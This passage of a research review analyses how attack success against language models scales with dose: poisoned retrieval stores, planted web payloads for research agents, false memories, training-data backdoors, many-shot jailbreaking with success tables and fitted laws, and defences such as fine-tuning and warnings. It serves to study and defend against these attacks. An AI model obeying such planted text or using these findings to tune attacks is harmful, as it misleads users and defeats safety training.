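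With twenty slots, the plateau would be at 64%. A researcher can therefore test whether the number of slots is causing a plateau by adding slots and planting enough passages to fill them. The plateau will rise if the slots were the limit, but stay the same if it came from immune tasks or a permission check.

The system in the policy-rule study stores 60 genuine rules for simulated military drones and ground vehicles that guard a set of gates. For each command, it gives a language model the three rules that match best. The experiment planted between one and 20 extra rules and tested 20 commands. A single planted rule reached the model's context for 17 of the 20 commands. With five planted rules, or 7.7% of all stored rules, an average of 2.65 of the three rules in the context were planted. Planting 20 did not raise that average. The share of planted rules that reached the context therefore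 fell from 85% with one rule to 53% with five and 13% with 20.

The study measured only this first step, counting a command as a failure whenever a planted rule was in the context, whatever the model then decided. Its data therefore don't establish its conclusion that such a small compromise is enough to corrupt mission decisions. The 85% figure is also imprecise, since 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%.

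In *PoisonedRAG*, an earlier and much-copied experiment, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) also found a plateau. They planted texts that supported a chosen wrong answer to a question. By default, they planted five texts per question and the retriever returned five. Attack success rose with the number of planted texts up to five and then levelled off; a sixth could only replace another planted text.

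A filter between the retriever and the model could produce a curve with a different shape. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that looks for the same influential words in several retrieved documents. In its balanced setting, the detector treats a phrase as suspect only if it recurs in at least four of the five documents. It flagged 88% of poisoned sets in attacks with five planted texts per question and 13% of clean sets, but Chen and colleagues warn that it is less sensitive to attacks with fewer planted texts. If the software discarded every flagged set, the average internal dose could rise over the first few planted texts and then fall as more were added.

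### A response that rises after every passage gets through

He's experiment comes close to measuring the model's response on its own. He registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before the first attack, then planted one, three or five passages for each target question about UK building rules. LightRAG could place 20 chunks in the context, so five planted passages could not fill the slots. Every answer cited the planted passage when there was one, and answers cited about 99% of the planted passages when there were three or five, so the internal dose rose almost in proportion to the applied dose.

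He divided the 150 questions into two halves and poisoned each half separately:

| Planted passages per question | Attack success, first half | Attack success, second half | Correct value missing, both halves | Planted share of cited references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 10.7% | 37% | 22% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.1% | 48% | 32% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 26.7% | 61% | 42% |

Retrieval was already at its maximum with one planted passage, but attack success kept rising as more were added. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because none of 50,000 random reshufflings of the results produced such a strong upward trend. The fourth column includes some background error, since LightRAG gave wrong or incomplete answers to between 10% and 16% of the questions when nothing was planted.

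Success rises much more slowly with the number of passages than it would if each passage acted independently. Across both halves, one passage succeeded 13.3% of the time, three succeeded 16.2%, and five succeeded 24.2%. If the passages acted independently and had the same chance of success on every question, three would succeed 35% of the time and five 51%. The gap may arise because the attack works more easily on some questions than on others, or because the passages are too similar to count as separate. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because going from one passage to five raised the success rate by six percentage points in the first half and 16 in the second. These results come from a master's thesis on one retrieval system and one language model, so they are better evidence that success can keep rising than of how fast it rises elsewhere.

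The results also do not show what caused the rise. The number of planted passages went up fivefold, and their share of the cited references nearly doubled. The answers also cited about seven genuine references instead of 3.5, so the planted passages did not simply replace the correct evidence. To separate the effect of count from that of share, a researcher would have to control whether planted documents are added to the genuine ones or replace them.

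### Exposure on the open web

An attacker on the open web can't be sure that a deep-research agent will find the planted text, because the agent writes its own search queries and these change from run to run. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded whether the agent received a page containing the payload (exposure) separately from what the agent did next.

They gave the three agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling an internet contract. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to results from popular forum pages, so they published nothing false on the live web. No report mentioned the invented name without exposure, which gives:

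P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

| Agent | Pages with a payload | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

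Going from one page to three raised the overall rate by nine to eleven percentage points for every agent, but for different reasons. OmniThink's rate rose mainly because it found the planted text more often. Co-STORM's exposure hardly changed, and most of its increase came from runs in which the agent had already received the text. With 176 questions, the smaller changes in the fourth column could be due to chance.

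In a further test, Zhang and colleagues added the payload to every retrieved page from one section of a forum. OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but its overall mention rate fell to 20.0% because only 23.1% of exposed reports mentioned the invented name. Recording only the overall rate would have shown a rise and then a fall, but not that exposure rose throughout.

Exposure can also explain differences between topics. On 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended an invented compound in 10.0% of reports, about a third of its rate in the main experiment. Most of the difference came from exposure, which was only 21.5%. Once exposed, the agent mentioned the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the earlier 50.6%, so there is little sign that it was more cautious about medical claims.

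*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* counts only exposed runs when it calculates how often an agent recommends a fake brand. It keeps the applied dose constant, at 770 planted pages beside 72,039 clean ones, and varies how the planted pages present the same false claim. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the fake brand in 29.7% of exposed runs when the pages only asserted the claim, 38.6% when they worked it into a natural-looking guide or review, and 51.6% when they added apparent evidence such as ratings and reports. Kimi-K3 showed no such trend, with corresponding rates of 37.5%, 32.3% and 35.9%. For some models, then, the same number of planted pages can have different effects depending on how they present the claim.

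A record of exposure can show whether a defence keeps planted content from the model or helps the model after it has seen that content. In the same benchmark, two models recommended fake brands less often when they could search and open pages over several rounds than when they received one fixed set of pages. The benefit remained when the comparison included only questions on which the models had seen planted content in both setups, so at least part of it must have come after exposure rather than from avoiding the bad pages.

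### Planted memories

A planted false memory works only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it in a later session, and then acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each of these three stages on six models, using documents designed to make the assistant save a false memory about its user.

When the attacker wanted to influence a later action, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 91.5% of cases. In later sessions with a related request, a separate memory manager retrieved the memory 96% of the time, and the model acted on it in 79% of the cases where it was in the context. Multiplied together, these give an overall rate of 69%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 6.5%, 94% and 60%, which give 3.7%. Claude was somewhat less likely to act on a false memory in its context, but most of its advantage came from rarely saving one.

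Multiplying the stages' average success rates gives an exact end-to-end rate only if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages case by case, the end-to-end rates for related requests ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% across the six models. For unrelated requests, the memory manager retrieved the false memory only 13% to 18% of the time, and the end-to-end rate was at most 5%. In most of these sessions, the internal dose was zero even though the applied dose was still in storage. An assistant that loads all its memories into every session would lose this protection, although the models acted on unrelated memories in only 6% to 17% of cases where those memories were in context.

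Pulipaka and colleagues did not vary the number of false memories in these tests. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers questions about hospital records. For each new query, the agent retrieves the most similar past queries as examples. The planted memories contained instructions to substitute one patient's records for another's. When the memory held only two planted entries and the agent could retrieve up to three, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 62% of the time. Adding six genuine memories cut the success rate to about 7%.

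Doubling the planted memories from two to four made no significant difference to the attack's success rate. The retriever ranked memories by how closely the spelling of their queries matched the user's question, and genuine memories about the same patient matched better, so they usually filled the retrieval slots. With four planted memories, the success rate rose from 6% with three slots to 20% with five and 38% with ten. A graph of success against the number of planted memories would have been almost flat, even though the model was vulnerable. The experiment used one pair of patients, one question and older, small models, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the same ranking effect could occur in any memory with limited slots.

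### Count against share

The planted share of a document store is often a poor guide to risk, because the model sees only the texts retrieved for each question. Zou and colleagues reported an attack success rate of about 90% with five planted texts per question in stores of millions of texts. Five texts are only 0.0005% of a store of one million, but they make up everything the model retrieves if the system returns five texts and all of them are planted.

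He's experiment shows the opposite mismatch. The store held 850 genuine chunks and 375 planted passages, five for each of 75 targeted questions, so nearly a third of it was planted. Most of the planted text was irrelevant to another 75 questions that the passages did not target, and accuracy on those was only about four percentage points lower than without an attack, a difference that could have been due to chance.

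The size of the store still matters because a larger store may contain more genuine passages that outrank the planted ones. In a reproduction of PoisonedRAG, attack success declined as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. A researcher could check whether genuine passages are outranking the planted ones by recording the ranks of the planted passages as the store grows.

The planted share of the context seems to matter when a payload has to defeat contrary evidence, as it did in the research reports that Pan and colleagues attacked. In the hospital experiment, ten slots held all ten memories, four planted and six genuine, and the attack succeeded 38% of the time. With only two planted memories and no genuine ones to contradict them, it succeeded 62% of the time.

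This also explains why adding slots can help an attacker in one system and hurt them in another. In Sunil and colleagues' experiments, the planted memories ranked below the genuine ones, so extra slots let in more planted memories. In PoisonedRAG, the planted texts usually ranked at the top. With more than five slots, genuine texts filled the extra slots, and attack success fell.

A small share of planted text can be enough when the false claim doesn't have to replace a true one. Zhang and colleagues also added about 130 words to the end of full forum threads, making the planted text between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Between 30% and 53% of the exposed reports mentioned the invented name. A report can list an extra restaurant beside the genuine ones, whereas a false stair width has to replace the correct value. Adding a restaurant may depend mostly on whether the agent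 notices the planted text, and changing a stair width on how much evidence contradicts it.

Dose can also be measured by payload length. Zhang and colleagues tested payloads of about eight to 131 words on the topic of cancelling an internet contract. Exposed Co-STORM reports mentioned the invented name 15% of the time with eight words, 72% with 13 and 100% with 21, which left no room for longer payloads to raise the rate. OmniThink showed no clear trend with length. The samples were small, but for Co-STORM a single complete sentence seems to have had nearly the full effect. A dose measured in tokens would still treat the 131-word payload as about six times as large as the 21-word one.

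The number of planted documents can also matter more than their share in training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents changed the models' weights during training, so the figure doesn't indicate how many planted pages an agent would have to read during a run.

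## What happens as demonstrations of bad behaviour accumulate in a prompt?

Besides false claims and instructions, a prompt can contain examples of an assistant behaving badly, called demonstrations or shots, which the model may imitate. Researchers have tested from zero to more than two hundred shots in one prompt, a much wider range than for planted documents, so these experiments show more of the curve. In most of them, the attacker writes the entire chat prompt, which differs from an agent reading a planted page.

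The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word. Developers and users rely on this ability, so removing it would make a model much less useful.

### From five shots to 256

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tests a prompt that starts with an invented conversation, in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and ends with a new harmful request. The dose is the number of exchanges in the invented conversation. Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, and the others used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All of these models date from 2023.

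Anil and colleagues say in summary that the attack failed with five shots and succeeded consistently with 256. Their detailed figures for harmful requests to Claude 2.0 are less clear-cut. The last column below shows calculated deception rates, assuming that every shot has the same independent chance of success. That chance is set so that the calculated rate matches the measured rate at 205 shots.

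| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Deception, if shots were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 4.9% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% | 55.5% |
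| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% | 72.7% |

The measured rates are all multiples of 1/256, so each category probably had 256 test questions and an entry of 0.4% is a single answer. A language model identified refusals with about 98% accuracy, so the few successes at the lowest doses could be its mistakes. At 205 shots, success ranged from 39% to 73%, which is a serious failure of safety training, though the attack did not work consistently.

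The shots do not seem to act independently. From 32 shots upwards, the deception rates calculated by assuming independence are close to the measured ones, but at eight shots the calculated rate is 4.9% and the measured rate was 1.2%. The calculated rates are also too high at eight and 16 shots in the other three categories. Variation between questions can't explain this, because it makes a curve flatter, and the measured curves are steeper than the calculated ones. Early shots therefore seem to make later ones more effective.

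Anil and colleagues tested prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no plateau in the rate of harmful answers. The lack of a plateau is less clear for discrimination, where the success rate rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 shots. With so few questions, a ceiling near 70% fits the data about as well as a continued slow rise.

The dose needed also depends greatly on the behaviour, so a single figure for the dose that jailbreaks Claude 2.0 would mean very little. When the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions, Claude 2.0 did the same more than half the time after about eight shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes, all five models gave the bad answer almost every time after about 128 shots.

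Other members of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the requests, while the best attack HarmBench's developers had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

### A power law that looks like a threshold

Success rates reveal little about low doses, because a rate of one in ten thousand looks like zero in an experiment of ordinary size. Anil and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability that the model assigned to a particular bad answer, which they could measure however small it was. Its average logarithm followed a power law:

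−E[log P] = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, P is the probability of the bad answer, and E is the average over test questions. The left-hand side is zero when the bad answer is certain and grows as that answer becomes less likely.

With one shot, the left-hand side equals C + K, and a larger C means a more resistant model at every dose. The exponent α sets how fast the model learns from the demonstrations, since each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). K is the value the left-hand side approaches as the number of shots grows. If K is zero, P approaches 100%, and if K is 0.5, P levels off at e^(−0.5), or 61%.

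Suppose that K = 0, C = 20 and α = 0.75, and that every question behaves identically. Each doubling of the dose then divides −log P by about 1.7:

| Shots | −log P | P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 5 | 5.98 | 0.25% |
| 8 | 4.20 | 1.5% |
| 32 | 1.49 | 23% |
| 256 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 90% |

If both axes are logarithmic, the second column plotted against the first is a straight line. A graph of the third column in percentages stays near zero until about eight shots and then climbs steeply. Nothing in the formula changes at ten shots, although most readers would conclude from this graph that the attack has a threshold around there. The fifth shot raises P from 0.08% to 0.25%, a threefold increase that an experiment with 256 questions would almost certainly miss.

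The constants in this example are invented, although the percentages resemble the measured ones for deception. The example shows how a smooth curve can produce "no success at five shots, consistent success at 256". A straight line through the tested doses doesn't rule out a threshold between them or below one shot. The formula fails at zero shots, where it gives the bad answer a probability of zero. Anil and colleagues tried a modified version, with (1 + n/n_c) in place of n, which gives a sensible value at zero and fitted one of the yes-or-no tests better at low doses. A better fit is unsurprising because this version has an extra adjustable constant, n_c.

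Converting the published law into a success rate is harder than the example suggests, for two reasons. First, the law averages the logarithms of the probabilities. If a model gives the bad answer to one question with probability 90% and to another with probability 0.01%, the average success rate is 45%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.95%. A few very resistant questions can therefore greatly lower the figure derived from the law while having little effect on the actual success rate.

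Second, P is the probability of one exact answer. For a yes-or-no question, that is nearly the same as the probability of misbehaving. But the answer to a harmful request may be several paragraphs long, and any exact wording is extremely unlikely even from a model that always complies. Measured values of −log P for such answers are in the hundreds. A fall from 500 to 450 shows that the demonstrations are having an effect, but it doesn't determine the success rate.

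Anil and colleagues also found power laws of this kind when they gave a model examples from six ordinary datasets, including trivia and logic questions. This suggests that the jailbreak works by the same mechanism as harmless in-context learning. They also describe a toy model in which one component of the network averages a signal over all n shots. The random variation in that average shrinks as n grows, and the attack's success approaches its final value with a gap proportional to 1/n, which is a power law. Nobody has shown that this happens inside a large model.

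Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they learned the bad behaviour from fewer examples. Better in-context learning may make a model more vulnerable unless its safety training improves too.

### What training and warnings change

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. A developer could use it to make the model more resistant at the start (a larger C in the law) or to make it learn less from each demonstration (a smaller α).

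Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept, the height at which the line starts, but left the exponent about the same. They then fine-tuned models on harmless responses to many-shot prompts of up to ten shots and tested them on prompts of up to 30. This also raised the line without flattening it.

In the worked example, training that doubles C from 20 to 40 raises the number of shots needed for a 23% success rate from 32 to 81. Training that halves α instead raises it to 1,024, because halving the exponent squares the number of shots. A higher intercept can still protect a model with a short context window, because the attacker may run out of room. That protection shrinks when the developer offers a longer window, or when the attacker adds another kind of jailbreak that lowers the intercept again.

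A later experiment did flatten the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 examples. Some were ordinary conversations, and others were many-shot attacks followed by a proper response. They also tested a filter that strips out the special markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's. To get past it, the attacker has to use made-up speaker labels inside the user's message. The table gives the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate, with 100 test prompts for each figure:

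| Behaviour | No shots | 4 shots | Longest prompt | Longest prompt, markers filtered | Longest prompt, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, first dataset | 5% | 4% | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, second dataset | 1% | 6% | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful answers, third dataset | 1% | 3% | 21% | 0% | 4% |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% | 73% | 0% |

The longest prompts had 48 examples, except in the third dataset, where only 28 fit because the examples were longer. As with Claude 2.0, a few examples were enough to produce insults, while harmful answers took many more.

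Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on most of the datasets, but a small slope remained on the first dataset. Ackerman and Panickssery projected from it that jailbreaks might begin at around 256 shots, far beyond what they could test. They think their result differs from Anil and colleagues' because their training examples included made-up speaker labels. They also trained on attacks of up to 65 shots rather than ten, which could matter just as much. Either way, the exponent doesn't have to be fixed, and a fixed exponent may only describe what the first few training methods achieved.

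Anil and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. Putting 20 examples of refusals before a 205-shot attack reduced its success only from 61% to 54%. Warning Claude 2.0 before and after the attack that it might be facing a trick reduced success to 2%, and the warning worked about as well against shorter attacks. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning also made the model refuse harmless requests. An attacker who knew about the warning could try to write a prompt that counteracts it.

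### Does the content of the shots matter?

If demonstrations work by teaching a pattern, their topic should affect what the model learns. Anil and colleagues tested this with a final request about deception. Demonstrations only from the discrimination category failed, but those from every category except deception worked about as well as a set that included deception. A plausible explanation is that examples on one topic teach a narrow pattern, such as "this assistant answers discriminatory questions", while varied examples teach the broader pattern that the assistant answers anything.

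*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later complicated this by finding that varied demonstrations had no consistent advantage over single-topic ones. It tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, and measured success on 50 requests that the models refused without an attack. Kim and colleagues suggest that their examples, which came from public datasets, may have been more familiar to the models than freshly generated ones.

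More surprisingly, Kim and colleagues found that the demonstrations did not have to be harmful. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers led to at least as many jailbreaks as harmful ones, and meaningless filler text also worked. They then built prompts of the same length from different numbers of shots and found that success depended mainly on length in tokens rather than the number of shots.

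The curve was also non-monotonic. Success was high at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. But this pattern depended on an instruction at the top of the prompt that pushed the model to comply. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Kim and colleagues may therefore have partly measured how a long prompt weakens refusals when a jailbreak is already present.

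*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found a similar effect from surrounding a harmful request with long, harmless text. This attack succeeded 54.5% of the time on a Mistral model, compared with 12.5% for a many-shot attack. Many-shot success ranged from 12.5% to 50% across the four models tested.

Comparing these rates directly with those for Claude 2.0 would not show that newer models are safer, because differences between judges can be larger than any plausible difference between models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored one type of attack in two ways. A keyword check gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 2.7%.

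The results on length mean that, in a dose-response study, a prompt with no demonstrations is an inadequate control for one with 200, because the second is also tens of thousands of tokens longer. A fairer control would replace the demonstrations with the same amount of harmless text. Without one, a researcher may blame the demonstrations for an effect that any long document would have had.

### Demonstrations as evidence about the assistant

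A different account treats each demonstration as evidence about whether the assistant in the conversation behaves well or badly. The language model is assumed to act as if it updates by Bayes' theorem, multiplying its prior odds of bad behaviour by how much more likely the demonstrations are if the assistant behaves badly than if it behaves well. A safety-trained model starts with very low odds of bad behaviour, and every demonstration raises them.

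*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a formula. In its simplest form, each shot multiplies the odds by the same factor, and the probability of the demonstrated behaviour levels off at whatever the second hypothesis predicts. Arora and colleagues compared the formula with power laws and a logistic curve on small models trained on artificial data. When they fitted all the data, every formula had a typical error of 2.7% to 2.8% of the average value, so once again good fits within the tested range did little to show which formula was right. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the error was 4.9% for the Bayesian formula, 6.2% for the power law and 8.1% for the logistic curve.

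They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions safely. The training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but did not make that behaviour harder to learn from examples. This agrees with the finding that training raises the intercept but does not change the exponent.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, let the evidence from each new shot shrink. An ideal learner would gain the same amount from every shot, so N shots would add N units to the log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues discount this total by N^(−α), because earlier work had found power laws in in-context learning. The result is:

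log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds before any demonstrations, and γ is the strength of the evidence. Converting log-odds into a probability gives an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve when the horizontal axis is N^(1−α). (A Hill curve makes the log-odds rise with log N instead.) The halfway point, where bad behaviour becomes more likely than good, comes when the log-odds reach zero:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

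With b = −4.5, γ = 1.38 and α = 0.75, the transition comes at about 113 shots. If safety training lowers b to −5.5, the transition moves to about 252 shots. A modest change in the starting odds can more than double the number of shots an attacker needs, even though the underlying process is gradual throughout.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, and included between zero and 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona in the prompt. Three of the five main personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two were forms of moral nihilism. Yes-or-no answers make the response simple to measure, because it is the model's probability for one word.

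They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a persona. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, so it should shift the whole curve left or right. It did so within a moderate range of steering strengths. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results for both Llama-3.1-8B and a larger 70-billion-parameter model.

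The correlation is impressive, but it does not show that results from ten shots can predict what happens at 100. Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, not numbers of shots, so every fit used data from the full range of doses. A correlation over the whole range is also weak evidence of accuracy at very low probabilities, which matter most when a developer wants to know if a small dose is safe.

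*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) also provides some evidence from inside a model. It represents Llama-3.1-8B's internal state as a mixture of three personas. As the researchers added statements by one persona to the prompt, that persona's weight rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This is how a belief should change as evidence accumulates, but Yan and colleagues had no exact Bayesian answer to compare the weights with, and they call the evidence qualitative.

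### Where the two accounts differ

The power law and the belief formula aren't fully independent, because Bigelow and colleagues took the shrinking value of later shots from the power law. They still give different curves. The constants in the two worked examples make the curves agree at 32 and 256 shots:

| Shots | Power law | Belief formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not defined | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.0000002% | 4.2% |
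| 5 | 0.25% | 8% |
| 32 | 23% | 23% |
| 256 | 73% | 73% |
| 1,024 | 90% | 96.5% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 99.99% |

At low doses, the belief formula predicts a rate of bad behaviour that starts at a floor set by the model's prior and rises immediately, while the rate under the power law starts close to zero and stays there longer. At a high dose of 10,000 shots, the power law predicts that the model still behaves well in about 1 in 50 runs, compared with about 1 in 11,000 under the belief formula. If K is above zero, the rate under the power law has a ceiling below 100%, while the rate under the belief formula always approaches 100%.

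The harmful-request data for Claude 2.0 offer a rough test of the belief formula, in which each doubling of the dose adds more to the log-odds than the last. In all four categories, going from 64 to 128 shots added less than going from 32 to 64. For deception, the increases were 0.95 and then 0.59. The power-law example gives 0.88 and 0.72, which is closer to the data.

The belief account could still be right, because averaging over easy and resistant questions flattens the curve. Each question could follow the belief formula even though the average does not. Bigelow and colleagues' yes-or-no persona questions are probably more alike than requests for different kinds of harmful text. Running single questions repeatedly could show whether each one follows the formula, especially at low doses, where the two predictions differ most.

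### How much carries over to agents

None of these many-shot experiments placed the demonstrations in a tool's output, and none used a model that was current at the end of 2026. Anil and colleagues suggested that harmful content in a legitimate-looking textbook could change a model's behaviour once it was in the context, but they didn't test this. A gradual process can look like a threshold when the starting probability is tiny, and this probably applies to agents too. However, the numbers of shots do not carry over to agents.

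In the standard attack, the demonstrations look like the assistant's own earlier turns, which an attacker who controls only a web page usually can't write. Developers train models to treat text from users and tools differently from the assistant's own. The closest evidence is Ackerman and Panickssery's filtering test, which put the demonstrations inside the user's message with made-up labels. Harmful answers almost disappeared, but 73% of responses were still insulting. They suspect the attack was less effective on Llama-3.1-8B partly because the model was too weak to make sense of the unfamiliar labels. A stronger model might follow them more easily. Anil and colleagues found that changing the speaker labels did not reduce the attack's effect on the model they tested, and may have increased it.

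The attacker in a chat prompt also writes the final request, but in an agent that request usually comes from an innocent user who wants something else. The insult experiments are therefore a better comparison than the harmful-request ones, because the model misbehaved even though the last question was harmless, and it did so after far fewer shots. However, an insult is only text, while sending a user's files to a stranger requires the right tool call with the right arguments, and a model could treat that very differently.

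Space also limits how many demonstrations an agent can read. The longest harmful-request prompts used roughly 300 tokens per demonstration. STORM, one of the research agents described earlier, kept only 4,000 words of retrieved text, which would hold fewer than 20 demonstrations of that length. With 16 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers between 0% and 6% of the time. An agent with a large context window and no such limit on retrieved text could read hundreds of demonstrations, and short ones, such as yes-or-no answers, take much less space.

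Memory may be the easiest route for planted demonstrations. The hospital-records agent described earlier used retrieved memories as examples to follow, but the planted ones also contained explicit instructions, so we can't tell from that experiment how much of the attack's success came from imitation. An agent's own history can also supply demonstrations. If an injection succeeds once, the model reads the bad action at its next step as something the assistant really did. Later steps might then need less planted text, and counting only the attacker's payloads would understate the dose.

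## What do agent experiments show as payloads increase?

Experiments on agents cover a much narrower range of doses than the many-shot tests, often just one, three and five payloads. Three doses can show whether the attack success rate keeps rising after the first payload, but they leave most of the curve unmeasured. These experiments are closer to a real attack, though, because the planted text arrives in a search result, on a phone screen or through another tool, and the user has asked for something harmless.

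### Five fact-checking agents

In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the false passages that Zhan and colleagues planted among ten search results. Zhan and colleagues conclude from the average error rates that the effect saturates early, but the results for single agents are much less tidy:

| Agent | Nothing planted | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
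| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Average | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

With 150 runs in each cell, a difference between two doses has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Going from one passage to three therefore had a clear effect on every agent except Qwen2.5, while going from three to five had a clear effect only on DeepSeek-V3. The average hardly changes at that last step because it combines DeepSeek-V3's rise with the results of four other agents, two of which did slightly better with five planted passages than with three. The average would therefore badly mislead anyone running an agent on DeepSeek-V3. Still, the largest of five differences is usually partly due to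 chance, so the DeepSeek-V3 result needs repeating.

DeepSeek-V3 is also the only agent whose results fit a model in which each passage acts independently. If each passage had a 17.5% chance of misleading it, the error rates would be 30%, 52% and 67%, all within sampling error of the measured rates. A Hill curve with h = 1, a ceiling of 100% and an ED50 of 3.3 passages fits equally well, with rates of 35%, 55% and 66%. The other four agents' results fit the independence model poorly. Under that model, their error rates with one passage imply rates between 75% and almost 100% with five, but the measured rates were between 36% and 76%.

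When one passage in ten was adversarial, Qwen2.5 already showed more than 90% of the total rise. API errors left Qwen2.5 with fewer valid runs than the other models, 873 instead of about 1,050. A researcher could test smaller shares by hiding one adversarial passage among fifty genuine ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise and fall could easily be a plateau at around 40%. Between three and five passages, the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of 18 points, so they don't establish whether planting many passages gives the attack away. Excluding abstentions adds to the uncertainty.

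The style of the planted text mattered about as much as its amount. In a separate test, passages in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the agents 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for informal, hedged ones. The 18-point gap between the neutral and informal styles is slightly larger than the effect of going from one passage to three.

Zhan and colleagues also varied the size of a trap that wastes an agent's time instead of deceiving it. They added fake papers to a citation database so that following the references led in a circle of two, three or five steps. Agents that entered the circle wasted 55%, 54% and 56% of their retrieval steps, so a bigger circle did no more damage. This is probably because agents made only about two retrievals inside the circle before they escaped or stopped. Agents never read most of a five-step circle,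 so enlarging it raised the applied dose but not the internal dose.

### Copies and separate sources

A simple count of planted texts doesn't distinguish three copies of one text from three different texts. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on agents that recommend products and services. Planted pages promoting a brand the attacker chose replaced up to three of the ten search results. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended that brand in its answer.

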